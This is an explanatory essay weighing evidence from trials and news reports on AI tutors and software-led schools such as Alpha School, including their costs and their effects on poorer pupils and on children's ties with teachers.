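The least directed trial had the worst result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI study assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and drew on materials the instructor selected.

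Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. About 74 percent of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 percent were for comments on the student's own work.

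The arithmetic of low use counts strongly against blaming the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students who had it ever used it, and that 40 percent of those did so once. If the whole loss came from the users, each of them would have lost

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. The drop in online participation would have to be 6 SD among users, which is absurd.

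Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than use of the assistant. Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university, and students may have felt freer to use other chatbots once their course had an official one. The two groups of 15 instructors may also have differed by chance. Instructors mark their own students and decide how many online quizzes to set, so a few who mark strictly or set little work online could lower both measures. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students to an answer. The others left it in the default mode, which explains directly. The trial is good evidence that students ignore an optional AI tutor, but only weak evidence that AI tutors do harm.

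| Where | Who decided when students used the AI | How much they used it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | The teacher, in half of maths lessons | 69 percent reached 12 hours in eight weeks | 0.26 SD higher |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed it for their own courses | Some often, some once | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |
| Arizona | Teachers set the problems | Half solved two problems a week | Unknown: not random |
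| Tennessee | Pupils, in compulsory practice sessions | Median pupil sent a message on a third of practice days | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher, probably from practice |
| Maryland | Students | 15 percent ever used it | 0.37 SD lower, mostly not from use |

Students used the tool more in trials where an adult directed it more, but the trials also differed in many other ways. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and learning software tends to help more where ordinary teaching is weak, so the same lessons might add less in Tennessee. Trials that varied the adult's involvement but used the same software would give the best evidence of what adults contribute.

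### The same software with an adult added

Three pieces of evidence come close to comparing AI tutors with and without adults. The first is from Roee Naim, who runs tutoring companies in Israel and the United States (Naim 2026, *We built the AI study tool every parent wants*). His Israeli company made a maths app with more than 10,000 exercises and later added a free AI assistant. About 10 percent of students used it. The students' human tutors then began choosing exercises in the app, assigning them and asking about them at the next lesson. More than half of the students who got these assignments completed them.

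Naim discloses that he sells human tutoring with AI support. One of the two figures measures finishing a set task and the other measures opening an app, so they aren't directly comparable, and he reports no test scores. Still, his account fits the Italian trial, in which pupils with a student tutor were also more likely to attend their school's online classes.

The second comes from India. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) tested whether stronger support for using Khan Academy in school would raise both use and learning at 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh that all had the software. It reports what its title calls "massive learning gains". Khan Academy was ordinary practice software here, so the result is evidence about supervision but not about conversation with an AI.

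The third points the other way. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial by Robinson and colleagues (2026) of reading software in American elementary schools. Even with time set aside for it, pupils used it for only minutes a week. Encouragement from human tutors increased use but did not improve reading scores. The extra minutes may have been too few to matter. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* gives figures from a Stanford study published in June, possibly the same one. Pupils used the software for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when an hour was expected. Doubling two minutes of use would add only two more. Encouragement may also be the wrong kind of help if struggling readers need someone who can hear which sound they got wrong.

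### Tests without the AI

Pupils eventually have to manage without the tutor, in an exam or a job. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, some practised maths with a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that guided them through problems without solving them, and some with no AI. During the practice sessions, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor did 127 percent better (summarised in Ramirez, 2026).

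Everyone then sat the same exam without AI. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while those who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as that group. The guided tutor therefore prevented the harm, but the pupils who used it did no better in the exam despite doing far better in practice.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder version of the same result in a university course on mathematical proof. It compared 75 students who got an AI tool early with 78 who got it later. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework but 2.5 points lower on a midterm exam without AI, after adjustment for an earlier exam. The midterm difference could easily be chance. A lecturer who saw only the homework, which was most of what teachers had to go by during remote schooling, would have thought the tool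 was working.

Students can keep the benefits of AI help after they stop using it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later, the gain remained, and the essays they wrote without AI were also better in style and relevance, especially among those who had used the chatbot to explain ideas.

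These results probably differ because the students used the AI for different things. A pupil with thirty equations to finish can copy the AI's answers but learns little from doing so. An undergraduate who has to understand a new topic has more use for an explanation, and there is little to do in a supervised room except work through it. University students are also better than fifteen-year-olds at judging whether they have understood something, although the proof course shows that this doesn't always help.

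### Whether a better tutor would get more use

Developers reply that these trials tested early products. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" as a good tutor for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. But he and Low say AI tutors keep changing, and new ones can speak, draw and watch a pupil work. The makers of Amira, an AI reading tutor, say extensive earlier research shows that such software works when schools implement it well.

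Some evidence supports the reply. Half of the Arizona pupils did at least two problems a week, the amount associated with higher scores, compared with the usual one in twenty, although only 6 percent used Goblins for half an hour a week. They could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher, with Spanish and six other languages available, and the site reached some pupils who are often hard to engage. In *StudentBench*, faster AI replies were associated with more student messages on quantitative questions, and more messages with more correct practice. Pupils who can't say what confuses them may need software that acts first. The Hechinger Report describes one such design, in which a second program uses a student's answers and conversations to choose the next problem.

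Other evidence is less encouraging. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically during exercises, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often Tennessee pupils wrote to it. The always-on version came too late for their trial. When a mother in New Mexico showed Amira to her son, he looked at her and then at the screen as if to say this wasn't happening.

The Turkish results suggest that a tutor should withhold answers, but many pupils want them, so designers also face a conflict between learning and use. *AI wants to teach the class* (Korbey, 2026) describes a pupil working with Skye, an AI maths tutor in British schools. Asked to divide 40 by 6, the pupil pauses and says, "Can you give me the answer, please?" Skye suggests thinking about it together. A patient teacher would say much the same, but a child who tires of the questions can close an AI tutor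 and can't do that with a teacher, so a tutor that is stricter about answers may lose the pupils who need it most.

One way round this is to build the help into the exercise, so that pupils don't have to ask for it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with this approach involving more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Hamilton County. Pupils with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. Oreopoulos and Low describe the gains on a short test a week later as positive but small and imprecise. These results are much more encouraging than Khanmigo's unread chat window, though the follow-up came after only a week.

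To show that better design solves the problem, researchers would have to follow ordinary pupils for at least a school year, until the novelty had worn off. They would randomly assign classes to the new tutor, the old one or the same exercises without AI, all in the same timetabled sessions. The median pupil would have to ask for or accept help after well over 17 percent of mistakes, and keep doing so until summer. Scores on a test taken without AI would also have to rise for everyone in the class, and by more than they do after the same hours of practice without AI. If use rose but scores did not, as happened with the reading software, low use would not be the only obstacle.

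Even that would not show whether the software can work without a teacher, because none of these trials compared pupils using the same tutor alone at home, pupils using it in a supervised room, and pupils in an ordinary class. Private schools such as Alpha School already sell something close to the supervised room.

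## Schools that let software do the teaching

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, has no conventional teachers. Its pupils learn maths, reading, language and science from software, while adults known as guides motivate them and run the rest of the day. MacKenzie Price co-founded it in Austin, Texas, in 2014, and the software billionaire Joe Liemandt has since put $1 billion into it. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that Alpha planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 this school year, and that it charges $45,000 to $75,000 a year. Von Ahn forecast schools where software teaches and adults do the rest, and Alpha shows that the rest is a lot of work.

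### A day at Alpha

The most detailed account of a day at Alpha comes from an anonymous parent who moved three children to Austin in 2024 and described their year at GT School, Alpha's branch for gifted pupils, on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025). The parent likes the school but describes it much more frankly than Alpha's advertising does.

Pupils arrive at about 8:30 and begin with a group activity. Some time after nine, each child finds a place to work and logs in. The software has already assigned eight to twelve lessons for the day, which the children call their "minimums" and can do in any order. A typical lesson is a YouTube video followed by practice questions, mostly in IXL, a program that many ordinary schools also use. After each question, the child learns whether the answer was right and gets an explanation if it was wrong. Every 20 to 30 minutes the children run around outside.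 They finish at noon or 12:30, so the advertised two hours of learning take up the whole morning.

Afternoons are for workshops. GT pupils learned chess, debate and robotics, while fifth-graders at the main campus bought and managed a small rental property. Pupils also spend about 45 minutes a day on a personal list of tasks, such as assembling a piece of furniture alone or giving a talk to 300 people. They move up a level only after finishing the list.

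People still do some of the explaining. When a pupil keeps making the same kind of mistake, the software books a video call with a remote teacher, usually in Brazil. Pupils can also book calls themselves. The parent's daughter had more than one call a week.

In 2025 the software did not hold conversations either. The parent found no generative AI in it and compared it to a spreadsheet checklist that brings back old material at the right moment. In Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* (2026), Price says that Alpha uses AI to produce lesson plans and tests, "not chatbots". 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* cites leaked documents in which staff found that faulty AI-generated lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". Alpha disputed the report in a statement to Here & Now (*Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students*, 2026).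 Alpha's results therefore provide evidence about practice software in a well-staffed room, but little about AI tutors that talk.

Alpha works hard to keep pupils on task. The software records clicks and eye movements, and parents get a daily report on whether their child rushed or skipped explanations. A GT pupil who finishes the minimum work, with at least 80 percent right in each lesson, earns about ten "GT bucks", worth ten cents each, to spend on toys and snacks. Pupils earn more for doing extra lessons and when the whole class finishes on time. A keen child can make about $2 a day.

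The parent had tried the same IXL lessons at home for an hour a day in the summer before the move, and "it was a fight every time". At GT, the children once asked for a wireless connection at the park so they could do a few more lessons. Korbey reports that Liemandt, who paid for the software, credits technology with only 10 percent of Alpha's success and motivation with 90 percent. Those figures are a guess, since he can't have measured them.

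### What "2.6 times faster" means

Alpha has advertised that its pupils learn 2.6 times faster than others. The figure comes from MAP, a test that millions of American pupils take up to three times a year. Alpha divides each pupil's gain by the median gain of pupils of the same age who started at the same level. If third-graders who start with average reading scores typically gain 7 points between autumn and winter, one who gains 14 has grown "2x".

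Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, shows what goes wrong with older pupils, whose expected gains are close to zero. A strong ninth-grade reader should gain only 0.23 points in a year. One who gains 2 points, which could easily be luck, has grown almost nine times as fast as expected. An Alpha parent whom Piper cites alleges that the school then averages these ratios across all its pupils. Take that ninth-grader and a third-grader who gained exactly the expected 7 points:

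- averaging the two ratios: (8.7 + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.9 times faster
- dividing their total gain by the total expected: (2 + 7) ÷ (0.23 + 7) ≈ 1.2 times faster

In a group of two, one lucky teenager can make ordinary pupils look extraordinary. Piper adds that the gifted school's figure came from five children.

Many Alpha pupils still miss the target of growing at twice the normal rate. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) describes internal data that the *New York Times* obtained. Only 42 percent of pupils met the target in both maths and reading, and about half of pupils up to eighth grade missed it in maths. About a fifth of the private-school pupils started the year at or below the national median in maths, and 37 percent of them reached the target by winter. Doubling the typical gain would still be impressive for that many children, but the weaker pupils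 did worse, as they did with Gemini in Sierra Leone.

Even if the scores were calculated correctly, they wouldn't show what the software achieves, because Alpha chooses its pupils. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Meyer collected the admission conditions from application pages and interviews. Applicants spend at least a day at the school (kindergarteners up to five hours). They must be "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence", and no school may have suspended or expelled them. The admissions director asks each child privately whether they want to come, and turns away those who don't. Most pupils given learning software hardly use it, and Alpha avoids much of that problem by not admitting children who are unlikely to use it.

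The prizes also distort the scores, because some are awarded for test results. Wexler, in *The Alpha School Debate*, describes a girl who won a cart of pink merchandise for reaching the 95th percentile. A child who expects a prize will probably try harder on the test, which raises the score without any extra learning. Staffing also affects the scores. The parent in Austin counted one adult for every five children, and pupils at most schools with that ratio would probably do well.

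Justin Reich, who studies teaching at MIT, says in *What if I told you this school had no teachers?* (Daniel, 2026) that a fair comparison would be between Alpha's pupils and those at other expensive schools. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told Krudy and Miller that Alpha's figures are self-reported, cover part of a school year and adjust only for pupils' autumn scores. Piper still suspects that children who suit the programme gain more there than they would elsewhere, and the parent in Austin saw all three children advance quickly. Neither Piper nor the parent can separate the effect of the software from that of everything else the fees buy.

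It is also unclear whether the work takes only two hours. Guides and parents told WIRED that pupils worked late into the night to meet their goals, according to Arshad, and one parent described "stress and anxiety". Some of the unhappiest families were at the campus in Brownsville, a poor Texan city on the Mexican border, where Alpha charged $10,000. CNN saw documents in which about half a dozen families there raised concerns in 2023–24, though it also found parents who were delighted with Alpha. The Texas Tribune (2026), in a joint investigation with ProPublica, reports that some children left after falling behind or becoming anxious. Alpha vehemently denies those reports and says private records contradict them.

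Alpha also uses Brownsville as its main reply to the charge that it teaches only the rich. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that mastery there had risen from 30 to 80 percent across the grades. Jennifer Steele, an education professor who read Alpha's published report for the newsrooms, found that those figures covered only second-graders.

### The same software without the selection

In a pilot for homeschooled children, Alpha supplied the same software but no guides, classmates or rewards. Astral Codex Ten reports that the children used it for about two hours a day, as planned, and progressed academically at about the normal rate, compared with the 2.6 times that Alpha claims for its campuses. This is one of the few comparisons of the same software used at home and in a supervised room, and it favours the supervised room. But the families were self-selected, the campus figure is inflated,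 and the pilot removed the guides, classmates and rewards all at once, so their effects can't be separated. Normal progress on two hours a day is still a decent result, and a family that wanted to homeschool anyway might be happy with it.

Unbound Academy, a publicly funded charter school in Arizona, is a better test because it must accept every eligible child and asks for no test scores. It uses Alpha's software and method entirely online. It opened in autumn 2025 for grades 4 to 8, with room for up to 200 pupils, according to Government Technology. Pupils do two hours of software lessons at home and spend the afternoon in online workshops, on live video with teachers and classmates throughout. Alpha planned for about 20 pupils per adult in such charters.

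Unbound set itself targets for the end of the first year. Meyer found the results in slides for its board:

| Share of pupils proficient | Expected at the start | Target | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

In a class of 30, three children reached the standard in maths. Unbound had promised eighteen, and an average Arizona school manages ten.

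The education writer Jacobs notes that Unbound also claims its pupils learned 2.8 times faster than the national average on MAP. Both figures could be true if the children arrived very far behind, as many pupils of online schools do. The 34 and 40 percent were guesses in the charter application, so the low results don't prove that the children learned little, but they show that Alpha badly misjudged either its method or the children who would enrol. Pupils at ordinary virtual charters also did badly before AI, and an adult on a screen with twenty children can't see much more of them than teachers could in 2020.

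Alpha has also tried its method inside a public school, with similar results. Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter already close to being shut down, adopted the two-hour platform. An Alpha leader told state officials in May 2025 that most pupils had previously failed the state exams and that 50 to 60 percent now passed. But the official results, which The Texas Tribune asked outside experts to check, show the pass rate rising from 19 to 21 percent and the share of pupils working at grade level falling from 10 percent to zero. The state closed the school. It is hard to test a teaching method in a failing school's last year, so this is weaker evidence than Unbound's results.

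More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform, Arshad reports. Their schools can't remove struggling pupils and don't have Alpha's prizes. Two schools in Houston are piloting it, and the superintendent there, Mike Miles, said pupils spent longer on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. The two-hour schedule assumes a certain pace, and slower pupils need more time.

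### What regulators decided

By March 2026 Alpha had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved one, by a vote of four to three, according to Gizmodo's *Arizona School’s Curriculum Will Be Taught by AI, No Teachers*. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reviewed six of the applications. Officials in all of those states worried about what would happen to teachers. Many doubted that two hours could cover the required subjects, and a Utah official feared that guides would be more like life coaches than teachers. The most consistent objection was that Alpha had tried its method only on children who had scholarships or whose parents could pay. Nobody knew how it would work for pupils who were behind, had special needs or were learning English.

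Pennsylvania's refusal was the harshest. Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025) reports that the state called the method "untested" and said the application lacked even a list of courses. The state also found no adequate plan for disabled pupils. Other states also worried about the governance, because Price and her husband would sit on the charter's board while the school paid their companies for the software. In Arizona they promised to hand control to an independent majority by the end of 2024, and both were still on the board in June 2026.

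These decisions are weaker evidence about AI teaching than they seem. A careless application for an ordinary school could also have failed for lacking a course list, and Utah's officials learned that Alpha hadn't checked the state's curriculum standards. But Arizona's first year has so far supported the doubters' main point, that good results with selected pupils don't predict results with everyone else.

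Such a refusal can have little effect. In Texas, the State Board of Education rejected Alpha's charter in summer 2025, although the state's education commissioner had recommended it. A year later Alpha had more than 30 campuses in Texas, including virtual ones, and most had joined the state's new voucher programme, which pays for private schooling with public money. The comptroller's office, which runs the programme, checked whether a school operated in Texas, was accredited, had been running for two years and gave annual standardized tests, but not whether its teaching worked.

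New York's education department declined to approve Alpha as an independent school and called its proposed teaching "primarily online". More than a dozen families still sent their children to its Manhattan campus, described in WIRED's *Alpha School’s Ritzy New York City Campus Costs $65,000 a Year* (2026).

### A London class with coaches

In September 2024 David Game College in London started a one-year course, the Sabrewing Programme, for pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils usually take at sixteen. According to the college's *The Concept*, the pupils would have learning coaches instead of teachers. Adaptive software would teach all the core subjects, and the coaches would follow each pupil's progress and give feedback. A group of no more than 20 pupils, aged 15 to 17, has three coaches, according to the college's *10 Key Facts about the new GCSE AI Programme*. Pupils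 attend five days a week, working with the software in the morning and having workshops, practical lessons and physical education in the afternoon.

The college has since described the course differently. David Game College's *Revolutionising Education* lists one-to-one coaching and "small class teaching" as parts of the course and says that it suits ambitious pupils who are retaking exams or finishing them early, so people may be doing some of the teaching again. David Game College (2025) reported that 35 percent of its GCSE grades were in the top band, compared with 21.9 percent nationally, but this doesn't show how well the software taught, because the figure covers the whole college and most of its pupils may never have used the programme.

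Other schools in England mostly use AI to add to lessons. Skye, the maths tutor that wouldn't give a pupil the answer, helps pupils who have fallen behind, while their teachers still teach the class. The government is funding its own AI tutors, due next year, though most teachers who answered a union survey opposed the plan. George Greenbury, a former teacher who helped create an AI tutor called Inkling, told Korbey that some schools use it as a full-time teacher when they can't fill a post. He also thinks an hour with Inkling is better than an hour in his own classroom, though he has an interest in saying so.

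### Whether it saves money

| Where | What software took over | What people kept | Saved or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's private campuses | Most explaining, all practice and marking | Motivation, workshops, care, and video calls for pupils who are stuck | Far more spent than at an ordinary school |
| Unbound Academy | The same | Supervision by video and online workshops; parents supply the daytime care | No building to pay for, but parents must be free |
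| David Game College | Core subjects, at least at first | Coaching, workshops, practical lessons | Fewer specialists, but three adults to a group |
| Skye in British schools | Extra maths help for individuals | All the ordinary lessons and care | An added cost, cheaper than human tutors |

The largest cost of supervising children is the pay of the adults in the room, which for each child is roughly:

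staff cost per pupil = one adult's pay ÷ pupils per adult

Alpha paid its junior guides $60,000 a year in 2025, by the Austin parent's account, full guides $100,000 and head guides $150,000. Axios now reports a minimum of $100,000. Suppose that a teacher in an ordinary class of 25 also earns $60,000. Then the cost per pupil is:

- ordinary class: $60,000 ÷ 25 = $2,400
- charter with 20 pupils to an adult on the same pay: $60,000 ÷ 20 = $3,000
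- Alpha campus with full guides: $100,000 ÷ 5 = $20,000

The parent puts average pay for Austin teachers at $40,000, which would make the ordinary class even cheaper. Alpha's top fee of $75,000 would buy about a thousand hours of human tutoring at the $75 an hour mentioned earlier, or more than five hours every school day. Much of the fee pays for buildings and trips, but this is still an expensive way to teach.

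Replacing a teacher with a supervisor saves only the difference in pay. If the supervisor earned $45,000 and the class stayed at 25, the school would save $600 per pupil, and it would have to pay for software, laptops and repairs out of that. Charter schools get around $10,000 a year per pupil from the state, so the saving is at most 6 percent of the budget. Alpha instead paid its guides more than teachers earn, because it wanted people who were exceptionally good at motivating children.

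Larger savings require fewer adults. A school might put 50 pupils with one adult for the two hours of software and keep classes of 25 for the rest of a seven-hour day. That would halve the staff for two-sevenths of the day and save about 14 percent, or $340 per pupil. Halving the staff all day, which none of these schools has tried, would save $1,200 per pupil, but one adult would also have to look after 50 children at lunch and in the playground, which would invite bullying and make signs of trouble easier to miss.

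If all three coaches are there all day, the London class of 20 has three adults where an ordinary class has one, so it would save money only if each coach earned less than about a third of a teacher's pay. The college does avoid hiring specialists in maths, English and three sciences for 20 pupils. That is an advantage for a small school, or for one in a place where physics teachers don't apply.

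An online school saves the cost of a building, but parents have to take over the childcare, and nobody's accounts include the hours they spend at home. Software also takes over planning and marking, which could make teaching a much more pleasant job and perhaps keep people in it, but it doesn't reduce the number of children who need someone in the room.

### What would suit which age

Children aged five to seven need a teacher for nearly everything. They can practise reading aloud to a program for a few minutes, as Alpha's youngest pupils do, but someone has to sit close enough to hear what goes wrong. Alpha gets longer sessions by using rewards and more adults than an ordinary school could afford. When it opened a charter with fewer adults, it did not enroll children below fourth grade.

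For pupils aged about eight to eleven, an hour a day of software in an ordinary class seems more realistic. Fourth-graders lost the most ground in maths when American schools went remote, and Unbound's poor results come from children of about this age and slightly older. The adult in the class should be able to teach maths, because a nine-year-old who is stuck often can't say where. The software should replace worksheets before it replaces lessons.

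Two hours of software teaching a day could work for pupils aged about twelve to fourteen, provided that the supervising adult sets tasks and asks about them afterwards. The Tennessee trial showed that pupils of this age will practise in a supervised room and still ignore the tutor. Alpha's use of remote teachers is worth copying for this age group, because one specialist on call could help several classes whose supervisors don't remember algebra.

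Pupils aged fifteen to seventeen are the best candidates for something like the London programme, because an exam at the end gives them a reason to work and they don't need constant supervision. They would still need specialists for laboratory work and long essays, and a coach who knows them well enough to notice when they stop coming. Three coaches can easily know twenty pupils that well, but a school that adopted the software to save money would have to find out how few coaches it could manage with.

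## Who is harmed when AI replaces a teacher

Schools that are short of money or can't find teachers are the most tempted to let software replace adults. Many such schools also did worst during the closures.

### Who lost most when schools closed

In the 2020–21 school year, American areas with many Black pupils spent an average of 56 days in virtual schooling, compared with 36 days in areas with few, according to Jack and Oster's *Covid-19 Hit Hardest at the Most Vulnerable. So did School Closures* in Education Next. The averages were 53 days in areas with many Hispanic pupils and 43 in areas with few, and 57 days in areas with high unemployment and 40 in areas with low unemployment. As Fahle and colleagues note, COVID killed Black and Hispanic Americans at higher rates than White Americans, so many parents had good reason to keep their children at home, and officials did not necessarily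 force remote lessons on unwilling families.

Longer closures explain only part of why poor schools fell further behind. Fahle and colleagues describe an analysis by Goldhaber and colleagues, who found that high-poverty and low-poverty schools lost about the same amount of ground in districts that taught remotely for less than four weeks that year. Across all the districts they studied, the gap between rich and poor schools widened. About a third of the widening came from poor schools staying remote longer, and most of the rest came from their losing more in each remote week. With invented numbers:

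- richer school: 10 remote weeks × 1 point a week = 10 points lost
- poorer school: 16 remote weeks × 1.75 points a week = 28 points lost

The poorer school loses 18 points more than the richer one. Six of those points come from staying closed six weeks longer, and twelve come from losing an extra 0.75 points in each of its 16 weeks. If both schools reopened after ten weeks, the poorer one would still lose 17.5 points.

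Nobody knows for certain why a week of remote schooling did more damage in poor schools. Fahle and colleagues suggest that the schools may have been less prepared, that pupils may have lacked computers, or that parents may have had less time to check on lessons. Poor and better-off children in the same district lost about the same amount of learning, so the cause was probably more what poor districts offered than what poor parents did. That matters for AI because a district that replaces teachers with software does so for every child in its schools.

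Some pupils got hardly any remote schooling. Before the pandemic, about 11 percent of families with children in the average district lacked a computer with broadband. Some of their children followed lessons on a phone or looked for public Wi-Fi. According to Axios, UNESCO concluded that relying on technology first had left most learners worldwide behind.

Brookings' *Learning curves* (2025) finds that the gaps between Black and White, Hispanic and White, and poor and richer American pupils have stayed the same or grown since the pandemic. It also followed year groups in 28 states up to 2025 and found that, in maths, pupils who were older when schools closed had lower pass rates at each later grade. Children who were in grades 3 to 5 in 2019–20 regained a quarter to a third of their loss in the first year after it appeared, while those in grade 6 regained about 16 percent.

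### How substitution could repeat the pattern

Dmytro Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, expects that every child will soon have an AI tutor but only families who can pay will have a human teacher. *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers. One in five of those from families earning under $30,000 a year do all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7 percent of those from families earning $75,000 or more. This is good evidence that poorer teenagers already rely more on AI. But they still have teachers at school, so the survey can't show that poor schools are replacing teachers with AI.

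In one way, the present pattern is the reverse of the forecast, because the parents who pay most for AI-style schooling are rich. But at Alpha they are also paying for many more adults per child than an ordinary school has. If the forecast comes true, rich and poor children may well use similar software, but rich children will have more adults with them.

*Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024) describes how schools could come to replace teachers with AI without anyone deciding to. Schools would buy AI systems task by task, and money that could have paid for teachers would go to the companies that sell them. Once the systems ran much of a school's daily work, removing them would mean rebuilding that work. This was a prediction, and there is still little evidence to test it. A Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools found only 20 with strong evidence of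 cause and effect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Education's analysis of a bill about AI and school staff (*AB 2148*, 2026).

Where the software runs at home, as at Unbound Academy, supervision passes to parents, and those who can't work from home would again struggle most to provide it. Fewer adults would also know each child. Suppose that a teacher who sees a pupil for one lesson a day has a 10 percent chance, over a term, of noticing that something is wrong at home. A secondary pupil might have six such teachers, or two supervisors in a school where software gives the lessons. The chance that at least one adult notices is:

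- six teachers: 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent
- two supervisors: 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent

The supervisors would do as well as the six teachers only if each had a 27 percent chance of noticing maltreatment. A supervisor who spends all day with twenty teenagers might manage that, but one watching fifty teenagers at screens probably wouldn't. These numbers are made up, and younger children mostly have one main teacher anyway. But reports of maltreatment in Florida fell by about a quarter when school staff stopped seeing children, so the number of adults who see a child very likely matters.

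### Where AI has filled in for missing teachers

In the cases documented so far, AI has mostly supplemented teachers rather than replaced them. Latin Times' *Louisiana School District That Turned to AI Tutors* reports that the Jefferson Parish district turned to Amira, the AI reading tutor, during a severe teacher shortage. Pupils at one elementary school use it to practise reading, particularly those who are learning English or have special needs. Officials insist that it supports teachers and does not replace them. New Mexico required pupils from kindergarten to second grade to learn literacy skills from Amira, and parents objected, according to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026). Both states are among the poorest in America, which fits Korchevskyi's forecast, but two examples are too few to establish a trend.

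England comes closer to actually replacing teachers with AI. The plainest report is George Greenbury's remark that some schools use his AI tutor Inkling to cover empty posts, but he gave no results. Digital Watch's *AI teachers and deepfakes tested to ease UK teacher shortages* describes pilots in subjects such as maths. It also mentions a Lancashire secondary school that brought in a maths teacher who works by video from hundreds of miles away. That teacher is human, but local teachers objected because pupils still have nobody in the room who knows maths.

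It can be hard to tell whether a school is adding AI or replacing someone. In 2026 the district of Salamanca, on the Seneca Nation's reservation in New York State, agreed to pay nearly $60,000 for a humanoid robot called Sally. The district paused the plan after teachers, residents and state officials objected, partly because the manufacturer has a sister company with a stake in a maker of sex dolls. The superintendent, Mark Beehler, said no robot could replace a person in a school. He wanted Sally because his pupils travel one or two hours to see new technology. But the state's education commissioner pointed out that the district had promised the robot would not teach, yet had called it a "tutoring platform" in a presentation to its own board (Education Week, 2026). A former pupil said the schools should hire more people instead.

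### Pupils who already turn to chatbots

American pupils already use AI for company and comfort as well as homework. In a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, 90 percent had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). This broad category would include a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

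*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a lower figure for AI companionship, from a global Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people. About 33 percent said they had an AI companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the 7 percent without such a friendship had an AI companion, they would account for only 7 of the 33 percent, so most young people with AI companions also had a strong friendship in person.

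The most alarming figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that surveyed about 1,000 high school students in 2025. Nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI, according to KUNR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). The wording "or someone they know" can make a rare thing look common. If one student in a hundred had such a relationship, and each student knew about the love lives of twenty others, the share answering yes would be:

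1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19 percent

The true rate could be higher than one in a hundred, but the survey can't tell us.

Children who are already struggling use AI more. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, in which 55 percent of AI users who found maths hard used it for schoolwork every week, compared with 46 percent of other AI users. Daily users were lonelier than children who rarely or never used it. In the JED survey, pupils who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Neither survey can show whether using AI made these children unhappy or being unhappy led them to use it. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary research suggests that both happen.

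Students' ties with teachers may be weakening too. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, half of the students surveyed agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. That share may be too high, because people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. More concretely, Prothero reports that nearly a quarter of children would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking a trusted adult.

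Teachers lose a way of learning about their students when those questions go elsewhere. Beck Tench of Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving told ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) that "teachers can't see their students anymore". A girl who asks her teacher the same question about fractions three times shows the teacher what she doesn't understand, and perhaps that she isn't sleeping. If she asks a chatbot, the teacher may learn neither. Some students told the Harvard researchers that they had deliberately made their work worse because they feared a teacher would accuse them of using AI.

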